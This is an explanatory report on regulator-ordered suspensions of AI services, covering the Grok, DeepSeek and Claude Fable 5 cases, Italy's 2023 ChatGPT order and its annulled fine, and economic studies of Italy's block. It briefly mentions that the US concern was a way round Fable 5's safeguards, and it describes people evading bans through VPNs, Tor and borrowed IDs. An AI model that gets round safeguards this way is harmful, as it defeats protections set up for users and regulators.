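# Consequences of regulator-ordered suspension of a widely used AI service

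## What a suspension order is and whom it reaches

A suspension order is a binding demand or official request that a provider stop offering an AI service the public already uses, usually until the provider meets certain conditions. Since 2023, data-protection authorities, communications regulators and, in one case, the US Department of Commerce have issued such orders. The services affected include the chatbots ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI; DeepSeek, from China; and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. They also include Claude Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic had released three days before its suspension.

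A regulator's suspension order can leave existing users with access and cut off people who have no account with the service. In South Korea in 2025, people who already had the DeepSeek app kept using it. In June 2026, an order about foreign nationals also took Fable 5 away from Americans, including programmers who used it inside another company's product. An order's effects depend largely on which company the authority told to act and what else relied on the system that company switched off.

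Some government restrictions fall outside the definition. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Everyone else kept access, so the label was a limit on the government's own purchasing. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) lists other partial measures in American states, which restrict AI for minors, for uses such as therapy, or in places such as schools. Some cases are harder to classify. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court for an injunction that would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT, and OpenAI could respond to such an injunction by withdrawing some services from the state.

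The conditions for lifting a suspension vary. In April 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet a list of demands and promised to suspend its limit on ChatGPT if the company met them, according to the Garante's notice *ChatGPT*. Bernama (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications regulator said its restriction on Grok would last until effective safeguards were in place. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a service, such as refusals, filters, age checks and data protection. The Garante's 2025 order against DeepSeek imposed a "definitive" limitation and listed no steps that would end it.

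### Five forms, and what each leaves working

The first form of suspension order is a ban on processing residents' data. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so a company under such a ban cannot lawfully serve those residents. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes such an order against ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a power in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to limit all of ChatGPT's processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI then blocked users there. The Garante had issued a similar order against Replika, a companion chatbot, a few weeks earlier.

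Such a ban binds only the company, so its effect depends on whether the company obeys. DeepSeek's operators told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In the order that followed, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante noted that the app was no longer in the Italian app stores, but that the website still opened and registered users could still log in.

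Removal from app stores leaves more of a service working, by design. When DeepSeek's app was removed from South Korean stores in February 2025, only new downloads stopped. People who had already installed the app could still use it, and anyone could still use the service on a PC, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Nam Seok, an official of the Korean privacy regulator, said that the company had no suitable measure against copies already on phones and that blocking was "not easy".

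Internet providers can block an AI service without the company's cooperation. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut access to Grok in January 2026 over sexual images that it made of real people without their consent. In the Philippines, officials expected the telecoms companies to carry out the block the same day, SpaceDaily reported. A network block leaves the service and its users' accounts intact on its servers. The service keeps working abroad, so it can also work for a person who routes a connection through another country, usually with a virtual private network (VPN).

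An export control restricts who may receive a technology, based on nationality as well as location. The US directive of 12 June 2026 covered access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. It applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. Its other models remained available, which is a large part of why many customers could withstand the suspension.

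The last form is a rule that names no service but bans a type of product, or allows it only on terms that a provider may not be able to meet in time. China's rule on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, covers services that imitate a human personality to sustain an emotional relationship with the user. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires safety assessments of providers, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out. It does not cover customer-service bots, work assistants or educational tools. Each provider had to work out which of its features the rule covered. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) found that three leading companies reached roughly the same answer, removing user-built personas and keeping the general assistant. Smaller companion apps kept running.

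The European Union now also has a rule of this kind. Its ban on "nudification" systems, which generate intimate images of people without consent, applies from 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it. A general image generator that lacks such measures could therefore fall under the ban even if it was not designed for nudification.

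These forms also differ in the wind-down period, the time between notice and the end of service. China published its companion rule 96 days before it took effect, though users of the two largest platforms got only about ten days' warning that their personas would disappear. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the shutdown the same day.

### Orders and requests

The Korean regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while the company fixed its handling of personal data. DeepSeek agreed, so the pause was not strictly an order, and The Korea Times (2025) wrote that the company had "voluntarily implemented" it. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* (2025) recorded the pause as an order. A reader relying on that entry alone would think that Korea and Italy had done the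 same thing.

A person trying to download the app can't tell a suspension order from a recommendation the company has accepted, but the two differ for the company. The Garante's order against DeepSeek carried criminal penalties and administrative fines for disobedience, and it could be appealed to a court within 30 days, or 60 for a company based abroad. A company that accepts a recommendation has no such order to appeal, but it has some say over what it switches off. The word "voluntary" should be treated with some caution here, since the regulator making the request was also investigating the company. This report therefore counts officially requested stops as suspension orders.

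A request can also pass from one agency to another before any company receives a binding order. In the Philippines, the Department of Information and Communications Technology announced a takedown of Grok, but SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026) shows that the department's officials had to ask the National Telecommunications Commission to impose the block. The telecoms companies then had to carry out the Commission's order, and none of these steps required xAI to take part.

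### From the model to the person at the keyboard

Fable 5 is a good service to trace because so many companies stood between it and its users. Anthropic, the model provider, trains and controls the model. Other software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. Some customers connect to Anthropic's API directly. Others rent access through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers many providers' models alongside its computing services. A model gateway may also sit between the platform and the finished product. It receives requests through a single connection and forwards each one to the model the customer has chosen. The application, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, comes next, and the programmer who uses it is at the end of the chain.

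On 12 June the suspension took effect along this chain within hours. Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the cloud notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) added a note to its three-day-old launch announcement saying it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot. Amazon and GitHub lost the model because the order applied to their supplier, not because their hosting or reselling had attracted the government's attention.

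The other forms of suspension act at different points between the provider and the user. A processing ban also acts on the provider, but only for people in one country. Italy's 2023 order concerned ChatGPT, OpenAI's own application, rather than every product that other companies had built on OpenAI's models. Removal from an app store acts at the last step, and affects only people who do not yet have the app. A network block cuts the connection between users in the country and the service's servers. It should not affect another company's application that calls the same model from servers abroad, because that traffic does not cross the blocked route. A product rule like China's applies to an application, or sometimes to one feature of it, while the underlying model remains available for other kinds of request.

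An AI service has direct users, who open the chatbot or app themselves, and downstream users, the people and businesses whose own products or work run on someone else's AI service. Downstream dependence may go unnoticed until something breaks, and ordinary faults can expose it as well as suspensions. When Fable 5 failed in Copilot for a time on 30 July 2026, well after the suspension had ended, GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) traced the fault to an "upstream model provider". Copilot's customers could only wait or pick another model.

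Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, is mostly about finding these hidden dependencies. The firm suggested that companies check model names, aliases, routing logic and vendor documentation for anything that still pointed to the suspended models. It singled out software that automatically adopts the newest model, which could have made a business dependent on Fable 5 during its three days on the market without anybody deciding to use it. The firm also warned that, under export law, letting a foreign employee in the United States use a controlled model can count as an export, even through an internal tool. A downstream user might therefore lose the service and also have to show that it had stopped using it.

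A fallback, a second model or process that takes over when the first is unavailable, softens the loss. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic automatically sent some cybersecurity requests that the model would no longer answer to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also runs with safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those judged dangerous. A provider can tighten these classifiers without retraining the model, so a service may return from suspension under its old name but refuse things it used to do.

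Suspension orders largely cannot reach downstream users who run open-weight models on their own machines. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such a model, so no provider can later switch off every copy. This limits the Italian order against DeepSeek, which Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* describes as a developer of open-source models. The Garante was concerned about data going to DeepSeek's operators and on to China, but an Italian firm running a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own machines need not send them any data. Neither a ban on the operators' processing nor the removal of the app would stop that copy from running.

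### Stop, substitute, circumvent

A person who loses a service can stop doing what they used it for, or perhaps go back to doing it by hand. They can also move to a different service (substitution) or keep using the suspended one despite the order, for instance through a VPN (circumvention). People may well do more than one of these in the same week.

How well a substitute works depends heavily on the product. A programmer who lost Fable 5 in Copilot could select Opus 4.8 from the same menu. It is harder to say what would replace a companion chatbot that someone has talked to for years. The Associated Press reported in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) that Li Linlin, a Chinese user, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Other chatbots were available, but presumably none was the same companion. A user who leaves a large platform may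 also end up on a smaller app with weaker safeguards.

Circumvention is easy to overcount because some continued use is permitted. Koreans who already had the DeepSeek app could keep using it, since the suspension covered only new downloads, though the regulator asked them to be careful and to keep personal information out of their prompts. A Chinese teenager who registers for a companion app with an adult's ID number is circumventing the rule, and Just Security describes this as a known way around the age checks.

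The effect of a suspension is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which can't be observed. In these cases, simply comparing before and after is often misleading. On the day of the Italian order against DeepSeek, the company was already limiting new registrations because of what it described as large-scale attacks on its systems, so some Italians who could not sign up would have been unable to anyway. xAI had begun restricting Grok's image tools to paying subscribers two days before Indonesia blocked the chatbot, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). A fall in abusive images after the block could be partly due to either the restriction or the block.

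A common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose, with invented figures, that Italian programmers' output fell by 10 percent in the two weeks after the ChatGPT order of 30 March 2023. Easter fell on 9 April that year, so some drop was likely even without the order. If output fell by 7 percent over the same two weeks in a neighbouring country that kept ChatGPT, the estimated effect of the order is a loss of 3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that output in the two countries would have changed by the same percentage without the order. It also measures the effect of a suspension during which people could use VPNs and substitutes, which is smaller than the value of ChatGPT to someone who could not replace it.

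The main cases, in order of date, with the reasons the authorities gave:

| Date | Service | Authority | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Replika | Garante, Italy | Risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people |
| 30 March 2023 | ChatGPT | Garante, Italy | No privacy notice, no legal basis for training on personal data, inaccurate personal data, no age check |
| 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek | Garante, Italy | Inadequate privacy information; data stored in China without the required safeguards |
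| 15 February 2025 | DeepSeek app | Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea (by recommendation) | Excessive data collection; transfer of user data to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company |
| 10 January 2026 | Grok | Communications ministry, Indonesia | Pornographic images based on real people's photos |
| 11 January 2026 | Grok | Communications and Multimedia Commission, Malaysia | Non-consensual sexual images, including of women and minors |
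| 16 January 2026 | Grok | Department of Information and Communications Technology, Philippines | Non-consensual deepfakes of women and minors |
| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Department of Commerce, United States | National security, without specifics; Anthropic understood the concern to be a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 15 July 2026 | AI companion services | Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies, China | Emotional dependency, psychological harm, exploitation of vulnerable users |

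## Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023

Italian users lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing their personal data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with new privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age declaration. The Garante later fined the company 15 million euros. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine, ruling that the Garante had lost jurisdiction over the case. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

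### From the data leak to the block

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also risked exposing the names, email addresses and partial card details of subscribers to the paid version. OpenAI found the fault in an open-source library, fixed it the same day and wrote to everyone whose data might have leaked, including 440 people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined the company, gives these details. OpenAI notified the Irish data-protection authority, because it was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland, and assumed that the authority would inform its counterparts elsewhere. OpenAI did not tell the Garante, which learned of the leak from press reports.

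On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an emergency order alone. Such an order lapses unless the authority's four-member board confirms it within a month, Il Foglio (2023) explained. The board confirmed this one on 8 April. The order took effect immediately, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done to comply, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

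The leak had prompted the inquiry, but the order was mostly about how ChatGPT worked every day. The Garante gave four grounds:

- OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a recognised justification for processing such data, for example the person's consent or the company's own "legitimate interest".
- OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting and using their data. This applied to ChatGPT's users and also to people who had never used it but whose data was in the training material.
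- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum age of 13.

Azzollini (2023) pointed out in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that the Garante had limited data processing and had not blocked the service, despite what some people said. In practice this made little difference, because OpenAI responded by cutting off access from Italy. According to Freshfields' *Italian ban on AI chatbot lifted*, browsers with an Italian IP address could not reach the service.

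Italians could still use much of OpenAI's technology during the block. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, still worked in Italy, and products that other companies had built on OpenAI's API apparently did too. Google's rival chatbot, Bard, was not much of an alternative because it did not launch in the European Union until July 2023. Italians could also reach ChatGPT itself through a VPN, and economists later measured how many used one.

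### Nine conditions and what OpenAI did about them

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and its senior managers spoke to the Garante's board by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April the company asked the Garante to lift the order. The board answered on 11 April with nine conditions, which the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven, and the order would stop applying once it did. The other two had later deadlines, so ChatGPT could come back before OpenAI had met them.

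The right-hand column below comes from the Garante's account of OpenAI's letters, so for the most part it shows what the company reported doing.

| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages that covered training |
| 2. Let people, including non-users, object to the use of data about them that OpenAI got from third parties | 30 April | Put up a form for people in Europe to object or ask for erasure |
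| 3. Let people correct false data about themselves, or erase it where correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email; was still researching correction |
| 4. Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they first return | 30 April | Linked the policy from the home, login and sign-up pages; showed existing users a window with the links |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
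| 6. Let users object to training on their own data | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask everyone's age and shut out those who declare that they are minors | 30 April | Refused new users who gave an age under 13; let in those aged 13 to 17 who said they had parental consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification, and start it by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods on 31 May; chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
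| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and newspaper advertisements without prior agreement |

OpenAI worked fast. Lewis Silkin noted in *At the speed of AI* (2023) that the company had last updated its privacy notice the day before the service returned. The law firm also found the Garante's tone much more conciliatory than in March.

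Two of the seven early measures did less than the conditions might suggest. OpenAI could not reliably correct what ChatGPT produced about a person, so it offered deletion instead, which the third condition allowed if correction was technically impossible. In November 2023 the company told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for instance through further training, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether.

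OpenAI's age gate was weaker than the one the Garante had asked for. On 12 April the Garante said that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI also admitted teenagers who said that a parent had agreed, and the Garante still let the service return. Neither version would stop children who lied about their age.

### Who benefited outside Italy, and what was unfinished

The Garante required the tools for objecting and correcting "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI offered the form for opting out of training to all European users. VelvetMag (2023) quoted the Garante's statement of 28 April that some of the measures also reached people outside Europe. Anyone could read the new privacy policy, which was on a public website.

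Age verification remained limited to Italy. The Hill's *OpenAI* reported that when ChatGPT came back, the Garante welcomed the changes and urged OpenAI to meet the two remaining demands. OpenAI suggested several ways to check ages, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit cards, and noted that European countries had no common position. The Garante replied in June that the choice was OpenAI's. OpenAI picked Yoti, which, after a short trial, offered three kinds of check: an age estimate from a selfie, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary credit card charge. Yoti would give OpenAI only a session number and the result. Yoti put the average error of the selfie estimate at 1.79 years, which is too large to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old with any confidence.

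The information campaign went badly. On 15 May *La Repubblica* published an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI bought space in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. It also set up a web page and proposed making a video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. The company then offered to run messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante judged that the plans fell below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

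### Was the order justified?

The Garante had a good case that OpenAI was neglecting basic duties. On the day of the order, ChatGPT's privacy policy existed only in English, and the sign-up process did not show it before people entered their data. The policy covered data collected from users but included no information for non-users about training. OpenAI told the Garante that it began documenting a legal basis on 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February. It argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, had not expected it to become a major consumer service, and became subject to the GDPR only once people in the EU had taken it up. This may excuse the missing document, but OpenAI was still admitting that it had launched ChatGPT without one.

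There is also evidence that the order worked. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age checks, and claims that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. It also attributes OpenAI's decision to establish itself in Europe to wider European pressure. Both claims are overstated, because OpenAI said that it had added legitimate interest to its privacy policy on 14 March, and it incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, both before the order. The age gate and the objection form for non-users are better evidence of the order's effect, since the Garante asked for them on 11 April and OpenAI had them in place 17 days later.

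The objections at the time were mostly about urgency and proportion. On a mailing list of the Nexa research centre in Turin, Benedetto (2023) quoted the lawyer Carlo Blengino, who complained that the order did not explain why the president had to act without waiting for the board. OpenAI had fixed the leak ten days earlier, and ChatGPT had been public for four months. Another message on the list, signed Carlo (2023), called such emergency orders useless, ineffective and harmful to Italy. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate and argued that privacy concerns affect almost all online services. His point was partly fair, since Bing's chatbot, which also used an OpenAI model, kept running.

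The Garante could have set the same deadlines in March and left ChatGPT running, because it imposed the nine conditions under a separate GDPR power that lets an authority order changes without stopping a service. OpenAI probably would not have moved as quickly. It largely carried out the seven measures required for the service's return within three weeks. Of the other two, age verification and a national media campaign, one took until the autumn and the other ended in a dispute. This is weak evidence, since those two measures are also harder than publishing a notice, but it suggests that the threat of staying offline mattered.

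### The fine

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024, reached a decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. The regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign, according to its announcement (Garante Privacy, 2024). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first for generative AI under the GDPR.

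The Garante found five infringements. OpenAI had failed to notify it of the leak, could not show that it had identified a legal basis before training, had informed people inadequately, had no system to check users' ages, and had not carried out the campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023. The five did not include accuracy, which was one of the four original grounds.

OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma, the city's ordinary court, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the regulator's whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

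### Why the court annulled it

The judge relied on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company's data processing affects people in several EU countries, the rule gives the lead to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The lead authority coordinates with the others but normally takes the binding decisions itself. If a company has no EU establishment, the rule doesn't apply, and any national authority can act against it over data processing in that authority's own territory.

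OpenAI was in that position when the Garante stopped ChatGPT. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings and more than eight months before the Garante imposed the fine.

The GDPR has no explicit rule for an establishment that appears in the middle of a case. Both sides therefore argued from a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which national authorities coordinate. The board held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante read this as applying only to ongoing infringements. It had sent Ireland its files on those and kept its files on infringements it considered finished before February 2024.

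The judge disagreed, because the board had written that the question "mainly" concerned continuing infringements, which she read as including some that had ended. She also saw a practical problem, since a court would have to examine the substance of the case to know whether an infringement was over, before it knew whether the right authority had brought the case. Other national authorities with proceedings against OpenAI had already handed their files to Ireland.

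The judge decided only this one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. She did not rule on its arguments about the legal basis, the privacy policy, age checks or the size of the fine. The judgment therefore doesn't support any claim about whether OpenAI complied with the GDPR in 2023. She ordered each side to pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

The judgment also did not affect the emergency order of 2023. There was no lead authority then, and the judge accepted that the Garante had opened even the later proceedings legitimately. Even when there is a lead authority, the GDPR lets other national authorities take urgent provisional measures. The Garante could therefore probably still suspend a chatbot in an emergency, but a provider with a recognised establishment in another EU country would have good grounds to contest a permanent ban or a fine.

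### What is left of the case

Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority can pursue the alleged infringements. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects it to do so. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that it can. In *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), they argue that a lead authority's powers come from the company's EU establishment, and that OpenAI's conduct at launch ended before it had one. If they are right, a company could launch without any EU establishment and have one recognised before the first fine, and no authority could then punish what it did in between. The European Data Protection Board's opinion suggests otherwise, since it provides for the new lead authority to continue a transferred case. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

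An appeal would go to Italy's Court of Cassation, which hears challenges to single-instance rulings of this kind, as it did in a dispute between the Garante and another party (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). The day after the judgment, the Garante had only the ruling without its reasoning and told the Cross-Border Data Forum that it could not yet assess whether to appeal. The full reasoning became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. In mid-June ADVANT Nctm mentioned no appeal and considered the Italian case closed "for now". No appeal appears to have become public since, although the notice that replaced the decision on the Garante's website describes the removal as temporary.

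## What studies measured when Italians lost ChatGPT

For four weeks in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian internet connections but kept it open in neighbouring countries, which gave economists an unusually clean comparison. Two economists published a first estimate on 20 April, while the block was still in force. Larger studies followed, with different results. Italian programmers may have lost a few percent of their output, although one of the studies found no overall loss. Financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts. Two early figures, a 50% fall in programmers' output and a 9% gap in share prices, are much less alarming than they sound.

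### Comparing Italy with its neighbours

The main studies use difference-in-differences, with countries that kept ChatGPT as the comparison. The answer depends on which earlier period the researchers start from and on what they assume would have happened next. Here are some invented figures for daily contributions per hundred developers:

| | Two weeks before | One week before | During the block |
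| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 52 | 50 | 47 |
| France | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Gap | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Between the last two columns, Italy fell by 3 and France by 1, so the simplest estimate is a loss of 2. A researcher who starts from the average of both earlier weeks gets a loss of 3, because Italy was 1 ahead of France on that average and ended 2 behind. Another researcher might notice that Italy was already falling by 2 a week relative to France, expect it to end 2 behind anyway, and conclude that the block had no effect. All three calculations are defensible, and the real studies differ in much the same way.

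Researchers run a regression on thousands of people. It compares each person with their own earlier activity, so consistent differences in how busy developers are don't affect the result. It also removes the effect of anything that happened on the same date in every country. Any remaining change is specific to Italy, though the block may not have caused it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied software developers in the first days of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it in 2024 with a larger paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for sixteen weeks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied listed companies and the analysts who cover them.

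| Study | Who | Period in 2023 | Main outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | 1,786 developers in Italy; 6,407 in Austria and France | 27 March to 11 April | Software releases; total activity; code uploads |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 revision | 36,358 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 27–30 March against 3–6 April | Whether a developer did productive work that day; proposed changes accepted |
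| Bonabi and colleagues | 21,151 developers in Italy; 66,871 in France and Portugal | 4 February to 26 May | Code contributions; help given to others; new programming languages |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | 228 companies in Italy; 228 similar ones in the rest of the EU and the UK | 31 March to 28 April for share prices | Share returns; analysts' forecasts; trading costs |

### Programmers' output

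All the programming data come from GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. Many users list where they live, and GitHub timestamps every action in a public project, so researchers can follow individuals from day to day. They can't see private projects, which include much commercial software.

The 50% figure comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper and is based on releases, which are versions of a program that developers have packaged for other people to install. On an average day, 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. On 3 and 4 April, the first two working days of the block, that share fell in Italy by 1.2 percentage points relative to Austria and France. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that Italian developers' output had fallen by around half.

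That conclusion was too strong. About 960 of the Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so the fall means that roughly a dozen fewer people published a release each day, for two days. Total activity, code uploads and a broader index of output did not change significantly. Developers without an organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Over the next three working days, the estimated fall in releases was a quarter as large and no longer significant. Releases also tend to come at the end of a longer stretch of work, so some developers probably just delayed publishing.

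The same paper reported that the harm fell mainly on developers with older accounts and on those with 15 followers or fewer, which might indicate lower skill. The second finding is weak because the estimated fall was 1.1 points for developers with few followers and for those with many, and only the margin of error differed.

In their 2024 revision, Kreitmeir and Raschky stopped reporting releases separately. Their new main measure was whether a developer had uploaded code, closed an issue (a bug report or feature request), closed a proposed change or published a release on a given day. About 23% of developers did at least one of these on an average day, and the block had no detectable effect on that share. The exception was the share who closed an issue on a given day, which fell by 0.45 percentage points from 1.4%, or about a third. Among developers with accounts from before 2017, it fell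 by 0.8 points from 2%. The economists took this to mean that experienced people had been using ChatGPT for routine work such as debugging.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The economists tested ten outcomes on four groups of developers, and a few of those forty estimates will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall in closed issues was no longer significant at the 5% level, either overall or for experienced developers.

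Bonabi and colleagues found a larger effect. They measured productivity by adding up the projects developers started, the code they uploaded and the changes they proposed. During the block, the productivity of developers in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to that of similar developers in France and Portugal, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%. It returned to its earlier level after ChatGPT came back.

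They also counted the programming languages each developer used for the first time, as a measure of new skills. The count fell by 8.4%, but chance alone could produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten. The measure is also indirect, since a developer can start a project in a new language without learning much of it, and the count excludes languages learned without publishing anything.

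Their third result concerns knowledge sharing, meaning reviewing other people's code, reporting bugs and joining discussions. It did not change detectably during the block, but in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, it was 9.6% higher than before the block. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's return freed up time, which developers then spent on other people's projects. But this compares two periods when Italians had ChatGPT, and a backlog of reviews could explain the rise just as well. The only clearly significant increase came in the third week after the return.

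None of these researchers could see which developers used ChatGPT, so their estimates average over all developers, including those who had never used it. If, say, a fifth of Italian developers relied on ChatGPT in March 2023, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 32% among those who did. That is hard to believe for a tool that mostly answered questions in a separate window. Either many more developers used it, or part of the 6.4% has another cause.

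### Getting round the block

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, and Kreitmeir and Raschky measured interest in this from Google searches about VPNs. They used figures from other EU countries to estimate Italian searches without the block. Actual searches were 52.2 points above that estimate on Monday 3 April, on a 0-to-100 index, and averaged 20.6 points above it over the working week. Google scales the index to a country's own searches, so these figures do not measure the share of Italians, or of ChatGPT's Italian users, who looked for a VPN.

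The economists also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a connection comes from. Ordinary Tor use in Italy did not change detectably, but the number of people connecting through Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points, rose by about 9.4%. The economists thought that Italians chose bridges because they would be harder for ChatGPT to detect. This seems doubtful, because a bridge hides Tor from the user's own network, such as an employer's, but the connection reaches the website from the same kind of exit point either way. Some of the bridge users may have been getting past their employer's firewall, or doing something unrelated to ChatGPT.

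These figures measure volumes of searches and connections, and nobody counted the Italians who reached ChatGPT. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) add some anecdotal evidence in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*. They collected 15,005 Italian posts on X that mentioned ChatGPT together with words such as "privacy", "block" or "VPN". They read 750 posts closely and found 14 people who said they were using a VPN, 17 posts that explained how to use one and 11 that advertised other chatbots. Several searches for free VPNs and one for PizzaGPT, a substitute, were among those that rose fastest alongside "ChatGPT".

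The same researchers used software to classify the tone of the posts. The negative share rose from 34% before the block to 61% during it, then fell to 36% afterwards. Of the 152 posts in the sample that gave a reason for their view, 100 opposed the order and 52 supported it, though the most common single argument, privacy and data security, was in favor. This is decent evidence that the order was unpopular on X. The researchers also claim that such bans are probably ineffective, but they base this on people discussing VPNs, with no comparison country and no measure of use. They also leave out what the Garante wanted from OpenAI, much of which it got.

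Getting around the suspension was probably harder at work than at home. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that listed companies often restrict what staff can install on the company network, whereas many open-source programmers work for themselves or for small firms. The programming studies may therefore understate the effect on office workers.

### Why the programming estimates conflict

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall effect in the 2024 paper to its four-day window. They argue that this is too short to see the damage because software development runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. But when they limited their own data to the first week of the block, the fall was 8.7%, larger than over the full four weeks, which counts against their explanation. The two teams therefore disagree about the same few days on the same website, with French developers in both comparison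 groups.

The disagreement also can't be explained by differences in what the studies counted alone. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a developer did anything productive on a given day, which would miss a drop from ten uploads to five. But they also measured the amount of work and still found no overall fall.

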